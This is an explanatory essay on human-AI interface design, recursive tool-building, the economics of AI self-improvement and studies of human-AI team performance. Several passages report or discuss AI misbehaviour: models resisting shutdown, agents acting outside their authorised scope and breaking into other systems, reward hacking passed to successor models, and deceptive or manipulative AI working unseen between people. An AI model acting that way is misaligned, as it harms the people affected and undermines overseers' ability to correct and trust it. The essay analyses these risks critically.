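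Sahil accepts that some material should stay fixed and that people will sometimes want to give exact specifications. He has said less about how they should decide what to keep fixed. Contracts and drug doses are poor candidates for translation, but formatting seems a good one because mistakes in it are easy to spot and do little harm.

### Networks of care

Demski also explains how Sahil connects better interfaces to the risk that AI harms people. When someone gets an infection, their immune system responds before they notice anything. If that fails, they may treat themselves, then get help from relatives, then from doctors. Someone who drives on the wrong side of the road will hear from their passengers, then from other drivers and eventually from the police. Demski calls such arrangements networks of care. Nobody designed or runs the whole network, and it can be fooled or overpowered, but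 it catches many problems.

Demski proposes a robust network of care as something like a target for AI alignment. Engineers would build many tools that each fit into the lives of particular people, and would keep adjusting them, instead of writing down human values and building an agent to pursue them. A good tool would make it more likely that somebody notices and deals with whatever people care about. Demski stresses that this requires a close relationship between people and AI, which nobody can engineer at a distance.

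On this view, all AI risks come from indifference, meaning that a system fails to respond to something that matters to someone. A commenter objected that some risks come from incompetence. An AI doctor might respond to every symptom a patient mentions and still prescribe the wrong drug. Demski's definition might cover this case, since he counts a network as indifferent whenever it is inadequate to a concern. But then "indifference" describes almost any bad outcome and doesn't help an engineer work out which kind of bad outcome she is facing.

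The target is also hard to measure. Suppose a hospital gives its nurses an assistant that flags patients who are getting worse. The network of care improves if the nurses catch more problems, but it may weaken if they stop checking on patients who haven't been flagged. An engineer would need to know both effects, and Demski doesn't offer a way to weigh them against each other.

### What Sahil's collaborators have built

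Much of the practical work began in a project called Autostructures at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which volunteers form research teams. Around 20 people took part from January to April 2025. They produced eight prototypes of live interfaces according to Groundless' *Research* page, or ten according to a later announcement.

According to AI Safety Camp (2025), the participants then moved on to research tools and worked with causal loop diagrams, which use arrows to show how a change in one thing affects others and eventually feeds back. One team used AI to extract such structures from conversations, and another used it to combine models from different fields. A third worked on edits that depend on context, and a fourth on a wiki that would explain formal work differently to each reader and improve it using their comments.

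Some participants continued as fellows, and *Groundless Alignment Residency 2025* (Prasad, 2025) describes their three projects. Aayush Kucheria and Kuil Schoneveld were building a platform where people could share ways of viewing a text, so that one person's software could borrow from another's design and credit its maker. Jayson Amati's tool was meant to help people notice AI-generated material that looks relevant but isn't. Prasad sought $30,000 for the fellows to live and work together for three or four weeks, and raised $15,000.

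The third project is Adiga's Live Conversational Threads. While people talk, the program maps the threads of their conversation and how they relate, and participants can mark moments that seem promising. AI can later turn a marked idea into a formal statement suited to a particular use. Adiga released an early alpha version for testing and expects the quality of the mathematics to improve.

*Sculpted Interaction* describes a more specialised tool, the Metaformalism Copilot, which helps people check an argument. It breaks the argument into linked claims that the user can edit. For each claim, it drafts a precise version that people can still read, then translates that into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs. A verified proof can still be irrelevant, because Lean can't check whether the translated claim matches what the user meant. The readable version gives the user a chance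 to notice if the meaning has changed.

The post acknowledges that the translation into Lean often fails, that the program doesn't always break arguments down finely enough, and that large inputs can become expensive. Still, the AI drafts and the user decides whether a draft says what she means, which is a more specific division of labour than anything in Demski's definition of co-agency.

### Cyborgism and malleable software

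*Cyborgism*, a 2023 LessWrong post by Nicholas Kees Dupuis and the pseudonymous researcher janus, also argues for working closely with AI. OpenAI had recently published a plan to hand much of alignment research to AI systems, with people overseeing them. Dupuis and janus wanted people to provide the goals and direction throughout, and language models to provide a wide range of ideas. They favoured "base" models, which have learned to continue any text but have not yet been trained to act as assistants. These models can continue the same passage in very different ways, which Dupuis and janus considered useful.

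Their main example of a tool is Loom, which displays text as a branching tree. The user writes a passage, asks the model for several continuations, picks one, edits it and branches again. If she loses interest in a line of thought, she goes back to an earlier fork. Someone who chooses among five continuations at each of ten steps reads 50 passages and selects one of almost ten million possible routes. The user largely determines the direction of the text, even though the model may write most of the words.

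While Sahil wants AI to become as unnoticeable as the internet, a Loom user has to watch the model closely and learn how it tends to behave. Dupuis and janus also worried that tools good enough to speed up safety research would speed up the development of more dangerous AI. Sahil and Demski have since debated whether better interfaces could cause rapid growth in capability.

Malleable software is an older idea that doesn't depend on AI. A spreadsheet lets an accountant build a tool for her office without becoming a programmer. In a 2025 essay, *Malleable Software*, Geoffrey Litt and colleagues at the research lab Ink & Switch argue that people should be able to adapt all their software with similar ease. They want a gradual path from using a program to changing it, small tools that people can combine, and communities that create and share software together. In Potluck, one of the lab's prototypes,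 a cook can start with a recipe in an ordinary note, have the program pick out the quantities, and add a calculation that adjusts them for more guests.

Litt argued in 2023 that language models could let people who don't program write small pieces of code. But the 2025 essay warns that this won't be enough if the programs people already use remain closed. For example, AI could write someone a new calendar, but it couldn't change the one her employer requires. Ink & Switch proposes letting many tools work on shared data. This is less flexible than Sahil's idea of translating between everyone's private formats, but it lets two people check that they have the same document.

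### Will AI become inventive before it can protect itself?

Sahil expects a period when AI is inventive and cheap but still poor at protecting itself and seeking power. People could use that time to build AI into their lives and institutions in healthy ways. Demski calls this the autostructure period and thinks it could last for months, years or decades. Demski says Sahil's vision makes sense only if AI systems won't decide to betray people in the next few years.

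A common argument for expecting AI to protect itself is that a computer could in principle simulate a human being, and human beings protect themselves. Sahil replies that the simulation would disrupt reference, the connection between a thought and the thing it is about. Suppose someone copied your mind into a computer and placed the copy in a simulation of your bedroom. When the copy thinks about its bed, it isn't clear whether it means the simulated bed or the real one.

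The same applies to looking after itself. Your body works to keep its temperature within a safe range. The copy would do this for its simulated body, but its survival would depend on the temperature of a processor it couldn't feel. It would pull its hand away from a simulated flame but ignore a failing cooling fan. Sahil concludes that caring about one's own physical basis comes naturally to living things but not to software.

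Sahil expects AI systems to resemble people born unable to feel pain. On his account, such people may know what they should do to stay safe but lack the motivation to do it. An AI might similarly act out self-defence without really trying. He knows that some models already resist being shut down, but he doesn't expect them to become highly capable at it just because their other abilities improve. He also argues that connecting a powerful model to a program that gives it goals and tools won't fix the problem, because the parts would remain poorly integrated and people could exploit the gaps to shut the system down, however intelligent it was.

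Demski doubts this part of the programme most. He agrees that copying a mind could confuse its references but thinks a little work would correct them. For instance, someone could tell the copy where it was, and it could start to monitor the processor. He also questions the comparison with pain. Wikipedia's article on the inability to feel pain suggests that people with the condition get hurt because they don't notice their injuries, so they may lack information rather than motivation. Demski isn't sure which explanation is right, but missing information would be much easier to fix in a machine, for example with a temperature sensor.

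Several commenters raised similar objections. One suggested giving an AI information about its processor temperature and battery, and training it on tasks where these mattered, so that it would, for practical purposes, come to care about them. Another thought that current models accept being shut down for the simpler reason that they pursue short-term goals, and that this will change within the next decade if a projection by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, is right. A system with a long-term goal has a reason to keep running whatever it feels about its hardware. A third pointed out that people are also inconsistent about avoiding death, since few campaign for research into ageing, and that a poorly integrated AI could still be ruthless compared with us.

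Sahil's argument makes it plausible that self-protection won't appear automatically, but it gives much less reason to think that self-protection will arrive late, because developers have ordinary commercial reasons to add it. A company that wants an agent to work for a week without supervision will train it to save its progress, notice a failing server and move its work elsewhere. An AI could also seek money or computing power for some other purpose without caring about its own survival.

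Recent events make the premise harder to defend. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had acted outside their authorised scope, including by breaking into other organisations' systems. An agent can do this without trying to protect itself, so Sahil's narrower claim could still hold. But the programme depends on AI being safe enough to build into everything, and agents that ignore their limits to complete a task are a problem for the programme whether or not they care about their hardware.

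Groundless (2025) invited people to test a version of the claim through a project called *AI 2037*. Volunteers would make specific forecasts and bets about whether AI would keep struggling to have "integrity", and collect evidence for and against. That could make the argument more useful if the bets specify what behaviour would count as self-protection and set a deadline for it to appear.

### What survives if the premise fails

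Demski sees value in soloware even if Sahil's argument about self-protection fails. A photo program that suits its owner is useful even if some AI systems are dangerous. Its owner should still limit what the program can access, in case the model that wrote it made a mistake or added something harmful. The case against chatbots would also hold, because it depends on how people respond to a machine that talks like a person. Malleable software would be least affected, since many of its tools need no AI.

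Cyborgism is more exposed to a manipulative model. A person who reads every branch can reject a bad suggestion, but the model could influence her through the options it offered while she still felt that she was choosing.

Deceptive AI would do the most damage to live interfaces and networks of care. Sahil wants AI to work unnoticed between people, rewriting what each of them sees. A deceptive system would be ideally placed there, because no two people would have the same text to compare. Demski similarly argues that AI systems that deliberately express people's values in a subtly wrong way aren't really part of the network of care. Groundless lists deception embedded throughout infrastructure among its risks. It also argues that even if AI systems take a long time to become dangerous by themselves, people may be misled by reading too much meaning into the systems' output.

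### Evidence of benefit

Most of the evidence that these tools help people comes from their makers. People tried Live Conversational Threads at two research retreats and gave feedback, but Adiga reports no measurements. *Sculpted Interaction* says that its author has often found the Metaformalism Copilot helpful and that several friends tested it. The case for Loom relies heavily on janus's account of using it. Ink & Switch has learned a good deal from using its own prototypes at work.

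Such reports can show that a tool works well enough for somebody to keep using it, which is an achievement for software with one intended user. But the people who build a tool know it unusually well and want it to succeed. This bias is harder to correct for with soloware, because the maker and the user are often the same person. A researcher could still compare Live Conversational Threads with an ordinary transcript used together with a chatbot, by assigning each option to half of a set of meetings and checking a month later which ideas people had used.

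The controlled studies of DuetUI and CollabLLM come closer to this kind of test. They found that people were more satisfied when a system adapted to them or asked better questions, but they lasted a few tasks at most, with strangers doing work the researchers had chosen. Sahil's proposal concerns people who shape their tools over months for work they care about, and nobody has yet measured whether that leaves them better off.

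## Could tools that help build better tools keep improving each other?

In recursive tool-building, people use tools to build better tools, then use those to build the next ones, as when a blacksmith uses a hammer to make a better hammer. Engelbart turned this into a research strategy, which he called bootstrapping. In 1962 he proposed that computer programmers should be the first users of his system, because they could use their new abilities to improve it. His laboratory later wrote its own programs and reports with the software it was developing, and demonstrated that software in 1968.

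Engelbart later divided an organisation's work into three levels. At a bicycle company, level A is making bicycles, level B is improving the factory, and level C is improving how the company improves its factory. A gain at level C speeds up every later improvement. How long these gains continue depends on how much of each one carries over into the next.

### People, agents and successor models

The idea now covers three loops that run at very different speeds. In one, people improve their own interfaces. Ruth's improved plots might lead her to ask for a map that groups rivers by size, and using the map might give her an idea for another change. AI can write each version quickly, which makes soloware practical. But Ruth still has to learn each version and notice what it lacks, and a better map doesn't make her learn much faster.

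In another loop, AI agents write tools for themselves. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act in steps, such as running a program and reading the result. Suppose an agent has to combine river data from 12 countries. It writes a script to convert one country's format, saves the script with a note on how to use it, and loads it when that format appears again. The model hasn't changed, but the agent now does the job faster and more consistently.

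Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, review work of this kind and argue that many of the largest gains in reliability come from changing what surrounds a model. Agents can use memories of earlier work, reusable skills (procedures saved with instructions) and standard ways to exchange information with other programs. A surrounding program called a harness coordinates these. Good skills let an agent assemble tested parts instead of improvising each time. Zhou and colleagues list harnesses that improve themselves among the field's emerging directions.

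They also note that a model can take in only so much text at once, and that memories and skill instructions compete for that space. An agent's 500th script may therefore add less than its fifth, and could even make the right script harder to find.

AI can also help build its own successor. A model writes some of the code that engineers use to train the next model, which may then do more of the work on the one after that. Progress in this loop can improve the other two, since a stronger model writes better scripts and interfaces. But each round requires people to train, test and release a new model. People usually call this loop "recursive self-improvement", though some use the phrase for any technology that contributes to its own progress, and others only for a fully automated process.

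### An illustration of compounding

A simple model shows why the carry-over matters. The numbers are an illustration and don't describe any real system. Suppose a team improves its tools in rounds, and the first round makes it 50 per cent faster. Each later gain is r times the one before. If r is 0.5, the gains are 50 per cent, 25 per cent, 12.5 per cent and so on, and the team's speed is:

1.5 × 1.25 × 1.125 × …

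| r | Speed after 2 rounds | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.8 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 7.1 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 7.6 | 57.7 | No limit |

All three teams have tools that help build better tools, but two of the teams level off. The three look much alike after two rounds, so it's hard to tell from a good first year which kind of team it is.

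Faster work also shortens the rounds. Suppose the first round takes a year. With r = 0.5, later rounds level off at about five months each. With r = 1, the second round takes eight months, the first ten take just under three years in total, and the team would complete infinitely many rounds within three years. No real team could do this, so something the model leaves out must slow the team down.

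### The slowest step

The work that the tools don't speed up limits how much faster the whole job can get. If 80 per cent of a job becomes ten times faster and the rest stays the same, the new time is 0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 10 = 0.28 of the old one, so the whole job is about 3.6 times faster. Even if the 80 per cent took no time, the job would be only 5 times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

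It also makes r fall. After the first tenfold improvement, the untouched part takes up 71 per cent of the remaining time. A second tenfold improvement to the rest raises the speed to about 4.8 times the original, a gain of only 35 per cent. The team would do better to halve the time the untouched part takes.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude produced more code, the people reviewing it became the bottleneck. Anthropic, which makes Claude, called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

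The engineer Eric Drexler expects progress to come from easing many such constraints. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* describes thousands of specialised tools that each make some part of research easier, and rejects the older picture of a single AI that rewrites itself. For example, researchers once had to work out derivatives by hand to train each new kind of neural network. Software such as Theano automated that step, which let many more people enter the field and try more ambitious designs. Drexler thinks easing any one bottleneck brings only incremental change, but that removing all of them would be revolutionary.

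This fits the arithmetic well, but it doesn't settle how fast progress would be. Some of the savings Drexler mentions can happen only once. Better methods for choosing a model's settings have often cut the computation needed tenfold compared with trying every combination, but a team that already uses them can't make that saving again. His revolution also requires tools for the hardest bottlenecks, which may remain because nobody knows how to automate them.

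### What would make AI progress sustain itself?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out a version of r for AI research. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs, such as researchers or the computing power used for training. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Fully automating research wouldn't guarantee it, since automated researchers could also run out of easy ideas.

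Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

Each is an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in one thing that results from a 1 per cent change in another.

1. The return to research is how much algorithmic efficiency rises when research effort rises. Algorithms are more efficient if they reach the same ability with less computing power. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they set this at 1.
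2. The effect of capability on research effort is how much a better model adds to the work of the people and machines doing research. They have almost no evidence for it, so they calculate how large it would have to be.
3. The effect of efficiency on capability is about 6.5, measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points.

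The second quantity therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point has to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Seven such gains multiply research effort by nearly three, so one tripling of efficiency produces roughly the effort needed for another.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clearly measured benefit for engineers. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, which is a gain of 9 per cent per point, compounded over the 16 points. At 15 per cent per point, they would have become about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress probably isn't sustaining itself yet, though the return seems to be rising.

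The 9 per cent return is probably too high, because staff tend to overestimate their gains and their labour is only one part of research. The 15 per cent threshold is also uncertain. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year. Using that instead of the threefold figure, with nothing else changed, lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which is below the estimated return. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding with AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than the calculation assumes, each unit of effort achieves less and the threshold rises. The calculation is most useful for showing what companies need to measure.

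Cunningham and colleagues also explain how acceleration could start and then stop, which they call a growth spurt. AI may improve some parts of model training much faster than others. If a program uses its chips at 50 per cent of their capacity, for example, AI can at most double its efficiency, after which progress depends on other parts of training. AI could also get rapidly better at tasks that a computer can check, such as speeding up code, without getting much better at the messier work that most of the economy depends on.

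### A reproduction number for improvements

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the same threshold with a number like the one epidemiologists use for infections. An infection spreads if each case causes more than one new case. Similarly, a small improvement in AI grows over successive generations of models if its reproduction number is above 1:

reproduction number = potential gain × share that survives development ÷ rate at which progress gets harder

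Suppose, with made-up values, that the potential gain is 0.6, half of it survives testing and reaches the next model, and progress gets harder at a rate of 0.4. The reproduction number is 0.75, so the improvement fades. If the company gets better at testing and using what its AI produces, so that 80 per cent survives, the number rises to 1.2 with no change in the AI's ability.

Speed alone therefore isn't enough to tell whether improvements compound. In Burtsev's basic model, a company that doubles its budget makes faster progress, but its reproduction number stays the same. A loop's reproduction number can also pass 1 while its progress still looks ordinary for some time. Improvements can then multiply by at most that number in each development cycle, so the length of the cycle limits how fast gains can grow. The number falls back below 1 if research gets hard enough.

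Sharing can raise the return on each improvement. If an improvement at either of two laboratories leads to further improvements 0.7 times as large there and 0.5 times as large at the other, the total return is 1.2. That is above the 1 needed for gains to compound, while either laboratory alone would get only 0.7. This counts somewhat against soloware as a source of compounding gains, because a program that fits only one person has less to pass on.

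### What companies report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, has the most detailed figures on AI helping to build AI, though all of them are self-reported.

| Measure | Result | Who or what judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025 | Anthropic's records |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's records |
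| Output with AI compared with output without it | About 4 times as much (median answer) | 130 research staff, polled in March 2026 |
| Success on open-ended coding tasks | 76% in May 2026, up 50 points in six months | Claude |
| Speed-up of a program that trains a small model | About 52 times in April 2026, up from about 3 times in May 2025 | Running time, with fixed correctness checks |

"Merged" code is code that has been added to the company's shared codebase. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality. The company also expects that the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold.

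The training program gives the most reliable result because its speed can be measured objectively. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times faster. But AI should do best on this kind of task, where somebody else has set the goal and each attempt can be checked quickly.

Claude has also done more open-ended research. Anthropic had a group of agents study whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one, a problem in AI safety. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

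In another test, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked models to suggest a better next step. A Claude model that could see how each session ended judged that Anthropic's best model did so 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. The rise suggests that models are getting better at this kind of judgement. Because Anthropic chose only moments when the researcher had made a poor choice, the results don't show that models have better judgement than researchers. Anthropic says that Claude's judgement still has large gaps when it has to choose goals.

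Anthropic has an interest in impressive numbers, and Fortune (2026) noted that the June figures appeared as the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. *RSI Is the New AGI* collects several sceptical replies to the figures. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, saw some marketing in the report as well as sincere belief. Matthew Barnett, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, pointed to shortages of data and computing power. Others noted the gap between agents that carry out engineers' requests and agents that run the whole process.

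### From more code to more software

Producing more code doesn't necessarily mean finishing more products. Somebody still has to decide what to build, test it and get people to use it, and AI may not speed up those steps as much as coding. Users also have limited time to try new programs.

Some of the extra code at Anthropic may also be worth less than it appears. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic presents this as work that wouldn't otherwise have happened. If nobody thought the fixes were worth four years of an engineer's time, they were probably worth less than that to the company, even though they were useful.

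The extra code matters for recursive tool-building to the extent that it speeds up the next round. A tool that Anthropic's engineers use every day to run experiments could help develop the next model far more than a thousand programs that nobody uses.

### Keeping people in the loop

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), both then at Meta, argue that the field should stop trying to remove people from AI research. They propose "co-improvement", in which developers build AI specifically to do research with people. People and AI would choose problems, design experiments and analyse errors together, and each would improve the other's abilities. Developers would create tests of how well a model collaborates on research and train models to do better on them, as they already do for coding.

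They claim this would be both faster and safer than having AI improve itself. They point out that major advances in AI have usually combined new data with new methods, and that researchers found them only after many dead ends. People and AI are currently good at different things, so together they should find the next such advance sooner. They argue that it would also be safer because people who take part at every step have more chances to steer the work.

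The claim about speed depends on how good AI becomes. Anthropic's figures support it for now, since Claude is strong at running experiments and weaker at choosing which ones to run. But Weston and Foerster expect AI to overtake people in more and more areas. If it also overtakes them at choosing experiments, waiting for a person will slow the work, and a company racing its competitors will be tempted to stop waiting. The case for co-improvement would then rest on safety and on the value of people still understanding the work.

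The safety argument requires people to understand what they are approving. Anthropic quotes an employee who says that when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." A researcher in that position still formally approves the work but can't do much to steer it. Co-improvement would have to help people understand research better as well as produce more of it. Weston and Foerster include this in their goals, but theirs is a position paper and doesn't test whether co-improvement achieves it.

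### FOOM or POOF?

Sahil and Demski debate the loop between people and their interfaces in *Interface FOOM*, a recorded conversation that Groundless lists among its research. They discuss whether better interfaces could cause "FOOM", slang for a sudden, runaway growth in capability, or "POOF", their word for self-destructive wireheading. Wireheading means stimulating a reward directly instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. In experiments in the 1950s, for example, rats repeatedly pressed a lever to send an electric current into their brains.

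Engelbart's reasoning suggests how FOOM might happen. An interface that helped a designer think more clearly would also help her design the next interface, which AI could build the same afternoon. The obvious constraint is that the designer has to absorb each change before she can benefit from it. In a related talk, Sahil argues that you can't download kung fu, and compares forcing people and technology to integrate with forcing a friendship. If he is right, human learning won't speed up, and better interfaces would lead to something closer to r = 0.5 than to FOOM.

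POOF could happen if the loop improved the wrong thing. Suppose the designer asks an AI to adjust her workspace every evening based on what made her feel most productive that day. It learns to show her short, easy tasks and hide the difficult one she has been avoiding. Every round succeeds by her own measure, but after a month of feeling productive she has designed nothing. DuetUI's users showed a very mild version of this when they felt more efficient without finishing much sooner. Both FOOM and POOF remain speculative, but faster rounds would make a poor measure of success more harmful because the person would have less time to notice the problem.

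### When errors compound

Mistakes can build up the way improvements do. Suppose Ruth's assistant writes a program to clean her river data, and the program discards very high readings as sensor faults. The assistant then builds a flood forecaster and tests it on the cleaned data. The forecaster passes because neither it nor the test data includes the largest floods. Next, the assistant uses the forecaster to flag suspicious new readings. When a real flood arrives, the system marks it as a fault. Each tool has passed its test while making the original mistake harder to find.

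A code reviewer helps less if it shares the code writer's blind spots. If 10 in every 100 changes to a program contain a fault, a reviewer that catches 90 per cent of faults lets one through. But if it can't recognise half of the faults because it would have made the same mistakes, and catches 90 per cent of the rest, five or six get through. The risk is greatest when one model both writes and reviews the code, or when the reviewer was trained on the writer's output.

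Anthropic already relies on Claude in several of these roles. Claude writes most of the code, an automated Claude reviewer checks changes before they merge, and Claude judges whether coding sessions succeeded. Anthropic found that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. The result is encouraging, but the company describes those bugs as mistakes its engineers had missed, so it is better evidence of how well Claude catches people's errors than of how well it catches its own.

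Weston and Foerster say that one of the open problems in self-improvement is how reliably a model can judge itself. They also warn of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what the score was supposed to measure. A model that did this while helping to design the next model's tests could pass the weakness on to that model.

Human review is the slowest step in the loop, so a company that wants to go faster has a reason to automate it. But automating it may remove the only check that comes from outside the loop. People can keep an outside check without reading every line. Ruth could set aside raw gauge readings that no AI tool has touched, including readings from several known floods, and test each new version of the forecaster on them before she uses it.

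## Do people and AI do better together than apart, and will that last?

Ruth can use raw gauge readings to see for certain whether a forecaster has missed a flood. Most people who check an AI's work have no such record, so they rely on their own judgement and sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one.

Complementarity means that a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. For predictions, *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines it as the pair making a smaller error than either the person or the AI alone. Partners who discuss a problem may settle on an answer that neither first proposed, so they aren't limited to choosing between their initial answers.

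Many studies test only whether people do better with AI than without it, which is easier to show than that the two together do better than the AI alone. If a person scores 60 alone, the AI scores 90 alone and the two score 80 together, the AI has helped her a great deal, but her customers would have been better off with just the AI.

### When a second opinion helps

Suppose an AI decides 1,000 insurance claims and gets 900 right. A clerk then reviews them all. She wrongly overrides 45 of the right decisions (5 per cent) and corrects 30 of the wrong ones (30 per cent). Together they get 885 right, 15 fewer than the AI alone.

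In general, if the AI is right a share a of the time, and the person overrides a share o of its right answers and corrects a share c of its errors:

pair's accuracy = a × (1 − o) + (1 − a) × c

The pair beats the AI alone only if the person corrects more answers than they spoil. Let a be the AI's accuracy, c the share of its errors that the person corrects, and o the share of its right answers that the person wrongly overrides. Then c must exceed o × a ÷ (1 − a). At 90 per cent accuracy, c must be more than 9 times o. At 98 per cent, it must be more than 49 times o, because the AI gives 49 right answers for every error.

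| AI's accuracy | c must exceed | Corrections needed if o = 5% | Pair's accuracy if o = 5% and c = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 × o | 12% | 75.5% |
| 80% | 4 × o | 20% | 82% |
| 90% | 9 × o | 45% | 88.5% |
| 98% | 49 × o | Impossible | 93.7% |

The clerk is equally skilled in every row, but she improves the results of a mediocre AI and worsens those of a good one. When the AI is right 98 per cent of the time, she can help only if she overrides fewer than about 2 per cent of its right answers.

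She does much better if she knows where to look. Say the AI that gets 900 claims right also marks 200 claims as doubtful, and these contain 80 of its 100 errors. If the clerk reviews only those, with the same habits as before, she rescues 24 claims and spoils 6. The pair now scores 91.8 per cent and beats the AI. (This is a little generous to her, since the doubtful claims are probably harder to judge.)

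In an experiment reported in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), people worked with several AI systems that were all right 66 per cent of the time but differed in how well their stated confidence tracked whether they were right. The better an AI's confidence tracked this, the more often the person and the AI together did better than either did alone. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) proves that if a team combines two answers according to how confident each partner is, there is a threshold beyond which it can't beat the better partner. The proof covers only teams that combine finished answers, so it leaves open what two partners can achieve by dividing the work.

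### Two reviews of the experiments

The best-known evidence comes from before most people had used a language model at work. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. It reports 370 comparisons from these experiments on a common scale, Hedges' g, which gives the difference between two groups in standard deviations. A g of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

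On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, human-AI pairs did worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, they did slightly better (g = 0.19). That gain could be due to chance, since only 34 of the 370 comparisons involved creating something, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work usually combines a part that needs insight with a lot of routine filling-in, which the person and the AI can divide between them. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

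It mattered even more who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, pairs beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made things worse than leaving it alone (g = −0.54). One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe used the same method for several tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
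| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate in both tasks. By the formula above, people must have corrected at least 63 per cent of its mistakes about birds, but overridden at least 5 per cent of its correct answers about hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

That is discouraging for anyone who hopes better AI will make better teams, because as AI improves, there are more tasks where adding a person makes the result worse. It is unclear whether the results still hold for language models, which can explain themselves and hold a conversation. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) looks only at experiments with generative AI. It uses AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the numbers, and repeats the process as new studies appear. By October 2026 it covered 420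 papers, hardly any of which were in the earlier review.

Again, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is lower than the 2024 figure of −0.23, but the ranges of uncertainty overlap and the tasks differ, so the difference doesn't show that teams are getting worse. The −0.35 is also based on only 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers.

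Vaccaro and colleagues found better results, on both measures, when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This fits what they had suspected in 2024, when only three experiments assigned the parts in advance. But they tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The researchers themselves checked the agents' work, on 30 papers at each stage. Because the review accepts only peer-reviewed studies, it provides little evidence about models from the past few months.

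Averages can also hide teams that do well. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants decided how much stock to order. A conventional algorithm recommended an amount, a language model revised it, and in one version a person made the final decision. The three together scored about 10 per cent higher than the better of two pairs, the algorithm with a person and the algorithm with the language model. They succeeded at a decision task in which a person had the final word, a set-up that usually fails. The result comes from three simulated situations, so it shows that such a team can work but is much weaker evidence of how often it does.

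A person's existing knowledge still seems to matter with newer systems. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* describes a Harvard Business School study of 78 people who used AI for work outside their field. They came up with ideas as well as anyone, but in carrying them out, those whose skills were furthest from the task did 13 per cent worse than experts in it.

### Programmers who felt faster

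People may also misjudge whether an AI is helping them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial for METR with 16 programmers working on large, well-established projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks that needed doing, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI use. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

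The tasks took the programmers 19 per cent longer with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Economists and machine learning researchers had each predicted savings of almost 40 per cent.

Screen recordings show that some of the lost time went into writing prompts, waiting, and reviewing the AI's output, although the programmers spent less time writing code and looking things up. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. They also lost more time on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to beginners or new projects, where AI has more to offer. The trial compares people with and without AI, so it can't show whether the AI would have done better by itself. Its most durable finding may be the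 gap between the programmers' perceived and measured speed, which is a reason to doubt any survey in which people report how much AI helps them.

The tools have changed a great deal since then. Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the trial with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first study. METR (2026) estimated that tasks now took the returning programmers 18 per cent less time with AI, and the new ones 4 per cent less. Both estimates are uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect.

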